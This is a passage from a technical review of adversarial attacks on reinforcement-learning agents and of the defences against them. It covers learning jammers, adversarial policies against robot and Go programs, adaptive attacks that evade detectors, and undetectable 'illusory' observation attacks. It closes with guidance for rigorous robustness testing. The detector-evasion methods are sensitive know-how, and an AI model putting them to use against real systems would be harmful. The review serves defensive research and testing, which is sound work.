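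Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence is robust to different settings, but they varied only the settings of the defender's copy of the jammer. The real jammer was always an actor-critic agent, so no test broke the defence's distinctive assumption about its attacker. A jammer that learns by another method, or one that sweeps across the channels, might match the copy much less often. Whenever the copy fails to predict a block on the agent's first-choice channel, the agent transmits there and fails.

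### What the knowledge was worth

The attack reduced the agent's accuracy from 95% to 14%, a loss of 81 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the share of that loss that each defence recovered.

| Defence | What it assumes | Accuracy under attack | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14% | 0% |
| PID control | Nothing about the jammer | about 30% | 20% |
| PID control with extra feedback | Agent can tell whether a blocked channel had been good | 39% | 31% |
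| Two orthogonal policies | Nothing about the jammer | 50–52% | 44–47% |
| Imitation attacker | Jammer is an actor-critic agent | about 90% | 94% |

Knowing the type of algorithm appears to double the recovery, from less than half of the loss to nearly all of it. But part of the difference arises because the imitation defence relies on the primary policy, while the orthogonal policies are weaker even when nobody attacks. If the jammer always missed, they would still trail the imitation defence by 10 to 19 points, which is a quarter to a half of the 38-point gap.

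If both sides know the order of the channels perfectly, the agent can do no better than choose at random between the two good channels, and the jammer can do the same. They collide half the time, so accuracy is just under 50 per cent, and no defence can guarantee more against a jammer this good. The orthogonal policies came close to that level, although against a jammer that was far from perfect. The imitation defence reached 90 per cent, which was possible only because this jammer was predictable or had learned badly. That result is therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a stronger jammer, or against one whose method the defender has guessed wrongly.

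### Telling an attack from a changed environment

An agent's accuracy can drop suddenly because of an attack or because the order of the good channels has changed. In the second case, the agent should just retrain. To test whether the defences could distinguish the two cases, Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the channels without any jamming.

After the shuffle, accuracy with the imitation defence fell and then recovered towards 90 per cent, much as it did under jamming, so the defence didn't help identify the cause. It also slowed the recovery, because the agent kept trying to avoid a jammer that wasn't there. The orthogonal policies' accuracy dropped almost to zero after the shuffle, since both had learned the old order, but under jamming it hovered around 55 per cent and stayed above 20.

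This suggested a staged defence. When accuracy drops, the agent first switches to the orthogonal policies. If accuracy recovers, the agent concludes that there is a jammer and switches to the imitation defence. If accuracy stays near zero, the agent retrains without any defence. In the demonstration, the agent switched to the orthogonal policies at slot 2,000 and to the imitation defence at slot 10,000.

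The agent spent 8,000 slots at roughly 52 per cent accuracy and made about 4,200 successful transmissions. The imitation defence would have made 7,200 at its final accuracy of 90 per cent, and an undefended agent about 1,100. Waiting loses fewer transmissions than this comparison suggests, because the imitation defence also needs time to reach 90 per cent.

The first stage detects a jammer but doesn't identify its type. Orthogonal policies would probably also recover accuracy against a jammer that used a different algorithm, and the agent would then bring in an imitation of the wrong attacker. If a jammer struck just after the channels had changed, accuracy could stay low, and the agent would fail to recognize the jammer and retrain undefended during the attack.

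More recent detectors are designed to distinguish one jamming strategy from another. Aissou, Chou and Kim (2026), in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, train a network on known strategies and measure how widely the examples of each strategy spread around their average. If a new signal falls outside the range of every known strategy, the detector opens a new class for it, without retraining from scratch or knowing how many new strategies to expect. Against a learning jammer designed to stay hidden, the detector's accuracy was 20 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. The defender can then recognise that a jammer is unfamiliar, but still doesn't know the jammer's algorithm, which the imitation defence requires.

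### When retraining makes things worse

The obvious alternative to all these schemes is to let the agent retrain until it has adapted to the jammer. Three of the same researchers tried this in 2021, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*. Two transmitters, each with its own receiver, share four channels whose quality changes over time. In each slot, a transmitter picks a channel and one of five power levels, or stays silent. Both receive the same reward, the *sum rate*

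$$r=\log_2(1+\text{SINR}_1)+\log_2(1+\text{SINR}_2)$$

where SINR is the strength of the received signal divided by that of noise and interference together. If both signals are 15 times as strong as the noise and interference, the sum rate is $4+4=8$.

After 500,000 slots of training with deep Q-learning, the sum rate was about 8.4. The jammer used the same type of learning, blocked two channels at once and overheard the sum rate. It needed only 20,000 slots of training to bring the sum rate below 1.5, almost as low as an ideal jammer that always picks the right channels would bring it.

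Retraining under attack made the sum rate swing up and down, and eventually the policy collapsed. This happened because the transmitters share a reward. With two of the four channels blocked, the best results often come when one transmitter gets through and the other stays silent to avoid interfering. The silent transmitter receives the same reward, so the network learns to favor silence, until both transmitters hardly transmit at all. The collapse came after about 500,000 slots of retraining in one run and 1.45 million in another, depending on the network's random starting weights.

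The researchers chose here from policies that had already worked to some degree. They did not use orthogonal policies because they couldn't be sure that several such policies would all find clear channels.

1. Retrain under attack and save the model at regular intervals, 72 times in all.
2. Discard the last seven models, which were saved as the policy began to collapse.
3. Of the other 65, keep the eight whose moves between channels have the lowest correlation with those of the rest.
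4. Load the eight in turn, completing a full cycle every 720,000 slots. Each model goes on learning while it is in use, but not for long enough to collapse.

The average sum rate rose above 5, recovering about half of the loss the jammer had caused. The trained jammer now reduced the sum rate less than a jammer that picks channels at random. But the sum rate surged only around slot 2.4 million, early in the second cycle, when the attack had already lasted nearly five times as long as the agent's original training.

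The scheme makes no assumption about the jammer's algorithm, but the saved models come from retraining against this particular jammer, so they are not available when the attack starts. In one run the jammer itself collapsed at slot 2 million and rarely found the right channels again. A defender can't rely on that, because a jammer that reloaded its initial policy before each attack, as the 2020 jammer did, could recover.

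Retraining can also make an agent forget, even when it doesn't collapse. *Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting in Jamming Mitigation* (Davaslioglu, Kompella and Erpek, 2024) shows that a standard agent forgets earlier jamming patterns as it adapts to new ones. PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each pattern already learned, gave better results. Saving separate policies also prevents this forgetting but takes more storage.

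### A policy set that keeps learning

Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2023), in *Robust Network Slicing*, again make no assumption about the jammer, but they train the policy set during the contest with the jammer. Five base stations serve 30 mobile users over 16 channels. Each user's request brings a reward if the station completes it in time and an equal penalty if it doesn't. The jammer listens in one slot and blocks up to eight channels in the next. It gets no direct information about the damage it does.

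Each station has five policies. It keeps a table of the average payoff of each policy against five types of observed outcome, which stand in for the jammer's hidden choices. From this table it calculates an equilibrium mixture, as double oracle does, and draws a policy from it in each slot. Policy $e$ trains on the reward

$$R_e=u-\zeta\sum_{e'\neq e}\sigma_{e'}\,\rho(e,e')$$

where $u$ is the payoff, $\sigma_{e'}$ is the probability of using policy $e'$, $\rho(e,e')$ counts the channels that both policies would pick, and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy therefore loses reward for resembling the ones that the station uses most. If a single way of acting is best against every opponent, the probabilities should shift to one policy, so the set costs nothing when nobody attacks.

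The table compares this set with a single policy. In two of the tests, the jammer also used the method, with two policies.

| Jammer | Reward, one policy | Reward, set of five | Lost reward recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.90 | 20.08 | |
| One policy, same power as a station | 10.09 | 14.96 | 50% |
| Two policies, same power | 9.68 | 12.22 | 25% |
| One policy, a million times the power | 3.58 | 11.15 | 46% |
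| Two policies, a million times the power | 2.25 | 11.33 | 51% |

When the jammer also had a policy set, the benefit halved at equal power but did not shrink at the higher power. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs, so it is hard to know how seriously to take this difference. The way the set is built clearly mattered, since two earlier methods for training several policies recovered only 15 and 17 per cent of the loss against the single-policy jammer at equal power.

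### Predicting the jammer's next move

Newer anti-jamming research mostly studies how to learn about the jammer during an attack. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that if the defender ignores the jammer's reactions, choosing a channel becomes a simple bandit problem, and policies trained that way fail when a sophisticated jammer adapts to the transmitter.

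Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, measured how knowledge of the attacker affects learning time by comparing methods that use different amounts of information. Their radar sends each pulse in four parts, each on one of three frequencies, which gives 81 combinations.

EXP3, the bandit algorithm that PROTECTED uses, learns only from the result of the combination it tries. A second method also observes the jammer's frequencies and uses them to calculate how each of the other 80 combinations would have done. This removes a factor of $\sqrt{81}=9$ from the regret bound. A third method estimates the jammer's decision rule by counting what the jammer did each time the same recent history occurred. Deep Q-learning, the usual choice in this field, was included for comparison and, like EXP3, uses no knowledge of the jammer.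 The table shows roughly how many pulses each method needed before it consistently kept the signal about twice as strong as noise and jamming combined.

| Jammer | EXP3 | Deep Q-learning | Jammer's frequencies observed | Jammer's rule estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities throughout | 9,000 | 40,000 | 1,500 | 8 |
| Fixed rule based on the last two pulses | Never | 200,000 | Never | 1,200 |
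| Fixed rule with some randomness | Never | 1.2 million | Never | 2,200 |

Against a jammer that reacts to the radar, seeing its actions was not enough, and only the method that modelled its rule learned quickly. Deep Q-learning eventually succeeded without such a model, so here knowledge of the rule saved time but was not necessary for success. However, these jammers never learn. If the rule changed every few thousand pulses, deep Q-learning would never catch up, and the counts used to estimate the rule would soon be out of date.

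The guarantee for that method is also much weaker than its test results. The regret bound grows with the number of possible histories, and two rounds of radar and jammer actions allow more than 43 million histories. The jammers in the tests followed simple rules, and a more complicated rule could take far longer to learn.

Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, dealt with a jammer that does learn. It blocks three neighbouring channels out of ten, while a second jammer sweeps across the whole band. Zhang and colleagues object that earlier methods for modelling an opponent need to know the jammer's possible actions, and often its actual choice at each step, which is rarely realistic. Their receiver listens to the whole band instead, and a network predicts how strong the signals on each channel will be in the next interval. The agent picks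 the channel with the highest score

$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{10^{\,\hat{c}_a/10}}$$

where $\hat{c}_a$ is the predicted strength in decibels. A prediction 10 decibels higher cuts a channel's score to a tenth.

The defender's throughput was similar to that of a method that knew the jammer's actions, and about 10 per cent higher than with equilibrium play. Training took up to 70 per cent fewer episodes than standard deep reinforcement learning. The defender therefore didn't need to know the jammer's algorithm or see its choices, as long as it could observe every channel, which the 2020 agent could not do.

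The predictions help less when the jammer learns faster. In the main comparison, the jammer updated its policy once for every ten updates by the user. Throughput reached about 95 per cent when Zhang and colleagues froze the jammer's policy, but fell to 70 per cent when the jammer updated as often as the user, which was still well above equilibrium play.

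## Attacks trained against the whole defence

A learning jammer trains against whatever the defender is using at the time. Many tests of defences with auxiliary policies are less demanding because they use attacks designed to defeat only the primary policy. An attacker who knows about the detector, the selector and the other policies can look for one strategy that gets past all of them.

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the complete defence and $J(\mathcal{D},\nu)$ its expected return against attacker $\nu$. If the defence stays fixed, finding the worst attack is again an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker has more to keep track of, however, because the outcome also depends on which policy is in control and on what the detector or selector has stored. Suppose $\nu_0$ is an attack designed for the primary policy alone. An attacker bound by the same limits can still use it, so

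$$\min_{\nu}J(\mathcal{D},\nu)\;\le\;J(\mathcal{D},\nu_0)$$

A test with $\nu_0$ therefore gives the highest return the defence could possibly guarantee, and the true guarantee may be much lower.

For example, suppose the primary policy scores 100 without an attack and 10 under $\nu_0$. A detector catches $\nu_0$ in 95 per cent of episodes, and the fallback policy then scores 60, so the average score under $\nu_0$ is 57.5. A gentler attack that reduces the primary policy only to 40 but never triggers the detector does more damage to the complete system. An attacker that can trigger the detector on purpose and then reduce the fallback policy to 30 does even more.

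### Where a defence can break

An attacker can aim at five points, alone or in combination.

| Failure | How the attacker causes it | Schemes most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarm | Stays within the detector's normal range | Fallback policies |
| Forced false alarm | Sets off the detector so that a weaker policy takes over | Fallback policies |
| Unrecoverable state | Does the damage before the switch, so that no policy can prevent failure | Fallback policies and slow selectors |
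| Corrupted feedback | Falsifies the rewards or success signals that guide the selector | MLAH and bandit selectors |
| Shared weakness | Finds one attack that works on every policy | All policy sets, including random draws and votes |

The new search on the shielded robots and SUB-PLAY's test with access to every policy exposed weaknesses that attacks on a single policy would miss. Policy regret covers the further case of an attacker that reacts to the selector's earlier choices.

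An attacker can mislead a bandit selector with small changes to its feedback, as is sometimes true of other agents that learn from poisoned rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) describes how such changes to the rewards can steer a bandit algorithm to a poor option.

*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a lower bound on the tampering needed by attacks that work without knowing which algorithm they face. If such an attack succeeds on every algorithm whose regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ at least one half, then there is a task in which the total tampering it needs against EXP3, set to learn at the matching speed, grows at least as fast as $T^{\alpha}$.

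Ignoring constants, and with returns between 0 and 1, misleading the selector over 10,000 episodes would require total tampering of at least 100 if $\alpha$ is 0.5, or 0.01 per episode. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the minimum total is 1,000. A selector that learns more slowly therefore takes more tampering to mislead, but it also takes longer to find the right policy.

### A defence that worked until the attacker retrained

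In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed early on how retraining can undo a defence. They attacked simulated robots that had trained for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The attacker trained a new blocker against the fixed runner for 20 million steps, using only the runner's actions, not its network weights.

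The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the sight of it made the runner fall over. A blocker that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to defeat the runner.

Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner to check that its observations were the cause. The table gives the blocker's win rate in each case.

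| Runner | Adversarial blocker | Normal blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 86% | 47% |
| Cannot see the blocker | 1% | 78% |

These figures seem to support using an auxiliary policy, but they don't cover a blocker trained against both runners, which Gleave and colleagues did not test. Against the two blockers they did test, a defender could choose a runner at random, using the ordinary one in 66 per cent of episodes and the blind one in the rest. Neither blocker would then win more than about 57 per cent of episodes. A reliable detector could do better still against these two blockers.

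Fine-tuning the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10. However, a runner fine-tuned only on this blocker could no longer play well against a normal one. Even when training mixed the two kinds of opponent, the normal blocker won 57 per cent of games, compared with 48 per cent against the original runner.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversarial blockers against the fine-tuned runners, and these won at least as often as the first blocker had against the original runner. The new blockers tripped the runner by lying on the ground, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it, so fine-tuning had removed one weakness but left another.

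The new blockers also beat the original runner, so a policy set containing the original and fine-tuned runners would have had a shared weakness, even though only one of them was vulnerable to the first blocker. Gleave and colleagues still saw promise in repeated fine-tuning against a growing pool of opponents.

### Many rounds of attack and defence

Go is a favourable game for trying this. The best programs play far better than people, every move an attacker makes must be legal, and a stronger defence does not have to make normal play worse. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, a leading open-source program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, a danger that amateurs can easily learn to see.

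KataGo's developer added positions of this kind to its training, and the attacker's wins dropped to zero out of 50 games. After a further 1,155 days of computation on one graphics processor, the attacker won 47 per cent of 400 games, even though KataGo now searched far more positions before each move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo won most of its games against every earlier attacker. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, and training that attacker took about a quarter as much computation as training KataGo.

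A separate attacker that had never played the intermediate programs won 81 per cent of games against the final program when that program searched 512 positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program. When the program searched 4,096 positions per move, the attacker won only 4 per cent of games. The nine rounds had therefore made attacks harder, but a new attacker could still win most games at ordinary search levels.

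Tseng and colleagues suspected that the ring weakness came from convolutional networks, which process a board in small patches, so they trained a program based on a vision transformer instead. The original attacker won only 2.5 per cent of games against it, but a fine-tuned version won 78 per cent. Other strong Go programs also have this weakness. Using different network designs in a policy set can therefore make a particular attack transfer badly but still leave every policy open to the same type of attack. No one has tested whether one attacker could reliably beat both networks.

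Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, give a theoretical reason why retraining often fails. If the agent and the attacker learn at similar speeds, each may keep reacting to the other without settling down. The agent should instead minimise its *exploitability*, the negative of its return against the strongest permitted attacker:

$$\text{Expl}(\pi)=-\min_{\pi_\alpha}J\big(\pi,\;(1-\epsilon)\hat{\pi}_\alpha+\epsilon\,\pi_\alpha\big)$$

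Here the attacker controls another participant with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, so an $\epsilon$ of 1 means complete control. Otherwise, that participant follows its normal policy $\hat{\pi}_\alpha$. The attacker learns much faster than the agent, so the agent always trains against something close to the worst attack. In the proof, the agent's learning rate is proportional to $\delta^8$ and the attacker's to $\delta^4$, where $\delta$ is the permitted distance from the most robust policy. Halving $\delta$ therefore multiplies the ratio of the attacker's learning rate to the agent's by 16.

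The proof applies to policies stored as tables of probabilities, and its guarantee is an average over all the policies produced during training. The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. Liu and colleagues trained new attackers against each finished agent on simulated sumo robots, and the agent trained at two speeds was the hardest to exploit in a comparison that included self-play and training at a single speed. This tests the agents much better than replaying old attackers, but the result still depends on how well the new attackers learned.

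### Attackers who take no side

The neutral attackers in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* control bystander units in StarCraft II battles or extra cars in a driving simulator, and learn to interfere with the victim's task. The table gives the victim's success rate with two existing defences. CAMP uses noise to defend against false observations, and PATROL trains the agent by treating defence as a game against an attacker.

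| Task and defence | Under attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, no defence | 4% | 100% |
| StarCraft, CAMP | 6% | 100% |
| StarCraft, PATROL | 82% | 98% |
| StarCraft, PATROL, attackers retrained | 38% | 98% |
| Road junction, no defence | 28% | 72% |
| Road junction, CAMP | 44% | 82% |

CAMP made almost no difference in StarCraft. It helped more at the road junction, but part of the gain may come from better driving in general, since the success rate also rose without an attack. PATROL worked well until the attackers were retrained. Even then, the victim won far more often than it had without a defence, so the paper's conclusion that existing countermeasures fail is somewhat too strong. The number of attackers also changed in the test with retraining, so retraining may not explain the whole drop in the victim's win rate.

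Retraining the victim in a larger StarCraft battle raised its success rate under attack from 0 to 80 per cent, but lowered its success rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent. A defender with auxiliary policies could in principle avoid that drop by keeping the original policy for normal battles and using the retrained one only during an attack. The paper did not test this combination, and neutral attackers could train against both policies and the rule for switching between them.

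### An adaptive test of detection and repair

After detecting an attack, a defence can also repair the observation instead of changing policy. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) does this by leaving the primary policy unchanged and adding two networks that process recent observations. The same four researchers had built the detector and fallback for simulated robots two years earlier.

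1. The detector learns to reconstruct normal sequences of observations.
2. In use, it compares each new observation with its reconstruction. If any reading differs by more than a set threshold, it raises an alarm.
3. After an alarm, a second network, the *denoiser*, estimates the true observation and passes it to the primary policy.
4. Without an alarm, the primary policy receives the original observation.

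The denoiser trains on clean data and two types of simulated attack. One looks for the false reading that most changes the agent's action, and the other looks for the false reading that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The tests also included an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and another that plans a sequence of harmful actions and then looks for false readings that produce them.

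Without an attack, the defended agents kept at least 91 per cent of their reward. A false alarm does less harm than in a switching scheme, because the primary policy remains in control and receives a repaired observation close to the true one. The defence also worked well against attacks that did not take it into account. On Ant, under the attack that changes the action most, one policy earned a reward of 603 without the defence and 3,516 with it.

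Xiong and colleagues then tested attackers who knew about both added networks. Let $g$ be the denoiser, $d$ the detector's reconstruction, $s$ the true observation and $\tilde{s}$ the false one. For the attack that changes the action most, the joint objective described in their main text amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde{s}\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(s)}\;\big\|\pi(g(\tilde{s}))-\pi(g(s))\big\|-\big\|d(\tilde{s})-\tilde{s}\big\|_\infty$$

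The first term rewards a large change in the action after denoising. The second penalises the difference between a reading and its reconstruction, since a large one sets off the alarm. The other attacks change similarly, except that the reinforcement learning attacker simply trains with the defence in place.

Adaptive attacks reduced the defended agents' reward by at most 28 per cent compared with ordinary attacks. This happened on Ant, where the reward fell from 3,516 to about 2,530, which is 56 per cent below the 5,804 the defended agent earned without an attack. In 23 of the 40 comparisons, the reward was higher under the adaptive attack, by up to 63 per cent. The next table compares the worst of the four ordinary attacks with the worst of the four adaptive ones. The adaptive figures were calculated from the published percentages, and each name ends with the algorithm that trained the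 primary policy.

| Controller | No attack | Worst ordinary attack | Worst adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-TD3 | 3,506 | 2,219 | about 3,290 |
| Hopper-PPO | 3,201 | 2,615 | about 2,200 |
| Walker2d-TD3 | 4,712 | 4,005 | about 4,760 |
| Walker2d-PPO | 3,980 | 1,393 | about 1,170 |
| Ant-TD3 | 5,804 | 2,137 | about 1,770 |
| Ant-PPO | 5,538 | 1,042 | about 1,460 |

On Walker2d-TD3, all four adaptive attacks left the reward at about its normal level. For six of the ten controllers, an ordinary attack remained the most damaging.

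Knowing more about the defence can't make the best attack weaker, because the adaptive attacker could still use the ordinary false readings and get the ordinary result. When the adaptive attack does worse than the ordinary one, either the search failed to find good readings or the objective rewarded the wrong thing. Xiong and colleagues attribute the rises to the randomness in the two networks and the difficulty of fooling the policy and detector at once. That may explain why their search failed, but it doesn't show that a better search would fail too.

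The objective is flawed because it measures the harm after denoising, even though the denoiser never runs if a false reading gets past the detector. In that case, the primary policy receives $\tilde{s}$ directly. The objective therefore combines two routes that an attacker would do better to try separately, either avoiding the alarm and misleading the primary policy, or setting off the alarm and misleading the denoiser.

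The appendix also defines the detector term differently from the main text. There, the attacker tries to increase $\|d(\tilde{s})-s\|_\infty$, the distance between the reconstruction and the true observation. Since $\tilde{s}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $s$,

$$\|d(\tilde{s})-\tilde{s}\|_\infty\;\ge\;\|d(\tilde{s})-s\|_\infty-\epsilon$$

so pushing the appendix's term up eventually sets off the alarm that the attacker is supposed to avoid. If the experiments used this version, it could help explain the weak attacks. In either case, the 28 per cent fall is only a minimum for the harm an adaptive attacker can do. The test gives some evidence that the defence makes simple attacks harder, but it can't establish how the defence would hold up against a well-designed one.

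### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

Better detectors would help against many attacks, but some leave nothing to detect. In the work on illusory attacks mentioned earlier, Franzmeyer and colleagues study false observations that are statistically consistent with normal operation. If $\rho$ is the probability distribution of the sequences of observations and actions that the agent normally experiences, and $\rho_\nu$ is the distribution under attack, the attacker solves

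$$\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[\text{return}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu)\le\kappa$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easily one distribution can be told apart from another using data. It is zero when the two are identical. A *perfect* illusory attack has a divergence of zero, so the agent's experience has exactly the same distribution as it would without an attack.

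Their simplest example has one step and two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The agent has to take a different action in each, and its expected return is 1 without an attack. An ordinary attacker always reports the wrong state, which reduces the return to 0. But the agent then sees the rarer state in two-thirds of episodes rather than one-third, which makes the attack detectable.

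A perfect illusory attacker always lies about the rarer state and lies half the time about the common one. The agent then sees the rarer state in $\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{3}$ of episodes, as often as it would without an attack. The agent's expected return is 1/6. To remain undetectable, the attacker does slightly less damage than it could.

The ordinary attacker provides the detector with about 0.23 units of information per episode. If the detector is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 episodes, the formula for the delay in detecting a change predicts a delay of about 40 episodes. A perfect illusory attack gives no information, so the delay is infinite.

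For longer tasks, the attacker creates a complete false episode. In cart-pole, it first reports the mirror image of the true starting state. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate how this imaginary cart would respond to each of the agent's actions, and reports the results. The agent balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls, and all the observations it receives are consistent with the laws of motion.

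Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their agents a detector tuned to raise a false alarm in 3 per cent of episodes. The table shows the agent's reward under three attacks, with the share of episodes flagged as attacked in brackets. SA-MDP, an ordinary attack trained by reinforcement learning, had the same budget as the learned illusory attack, while the perfect attack could replace observations freely.

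| Task | Reward without attack | SA-MDP | Learned illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 (96%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught nearly every ordinary attack but flagged illusory attacks no more often than expected from false alarms. Staying hidden sometimes limited the harm. On Hopper, the perfect illusory attack removed less than a third of the reward. In a study with ten people, participants called 34 per cent of normal videos suspicious, compared with 32 per cent of those with illusory attacks and 81 per cent of those with SA-MDP attacks.

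No detector that sees only the agent's observations and actions can recognise a perfect illusory attack, however large its network or training set. A selector that relies on the same information will choose each policy as often as it does without an attack, so it would switch to a fallback policy only because of a false alarm.

The attacker needs a great deal of access to do this. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the environment behaves, and a perfect attack has to control every observation. If the environment has no randomness, the attack also has to start with the first observation, because once the agent has seen the true state, its own actions determine what it should see next, and any false reading would contradict that. A single sensor outside the attacker's control can also reveal the deception if it measures something the false episode gets wrong. Defenders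 worried about this kind of attack should therefore protect some of the sensors or rewards.

### What a sound test requires

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* observes that many defences have proved effective only in controlled experiments. A test against an adaptive attacker is also controlled, but it can be designed to look for the defence's weak points.

1. **State what the attacker knows and can do.** The description should cover the channel, the budget and access to each network's weights. It should also specify whether the attacker can see the selector's memory or the current policy. Tseng and colleagues, for instance, let attackers run the Go program on any position but not read its weights. Keeping a random draw secret until the program makes it is reasonable, but keeping the whole method secret is a much weaker basis for security.

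2. **Attack every component, separately and together.** For a fallback scheme, this means trying to avoid the alarm, trying to trigger it, and attacking the fallback policy once it has control. An attack on the whole system should measure the actual return, because an indirect objective can miss the most harmful route, as it did with detection and denoising.

3. **Average over the defence's randomness.** An attacker who optimises against one random draw may find an attack that fails on the next. Training should use many draws and measure the damage each one allows. The final test needs fresh draws, enough episodes and several training runs, with the spread of results reported alongside the average.

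4. **Retrain the attacker after every change to the defence.** PATROL's success rate of 82 per cent and KataGo's unbeaten run over 50 games both came from attackers that had not yet adapted. New attackers should sometimes start from scratch, because one that begins with an old strategy may only find variations on it. Gleave and colleagues' second blocker succeeded by a different method from the first.

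5. **Keep the strongest result.** If an ordinary attack does more harm than an adaptive one, the ordinary result counts, and the adaptive attack needs more work. It is also worth raising the budget until the observations contain no useful information. If the agent still appears to do well at a task that requires observations, something is wrong with the attack.

6. **Measure performance without an attack.** The defended system should face the same normal tasks as the original policy, with false alarms and needless switches included. The retrained StarCraft agents show how misleading it would be to report only their improvement under attack.

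No finite search can prove that a stronger attack doesn't exist, so testers should also report how much computation the attacker used. An attack that takes 5 per cent as much computation as training the defended agent is a more serious threat than one that takes 100 times as much. Thorough testing can take a lot of computation. In the nine rounds of Go training, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training the program to resist them.
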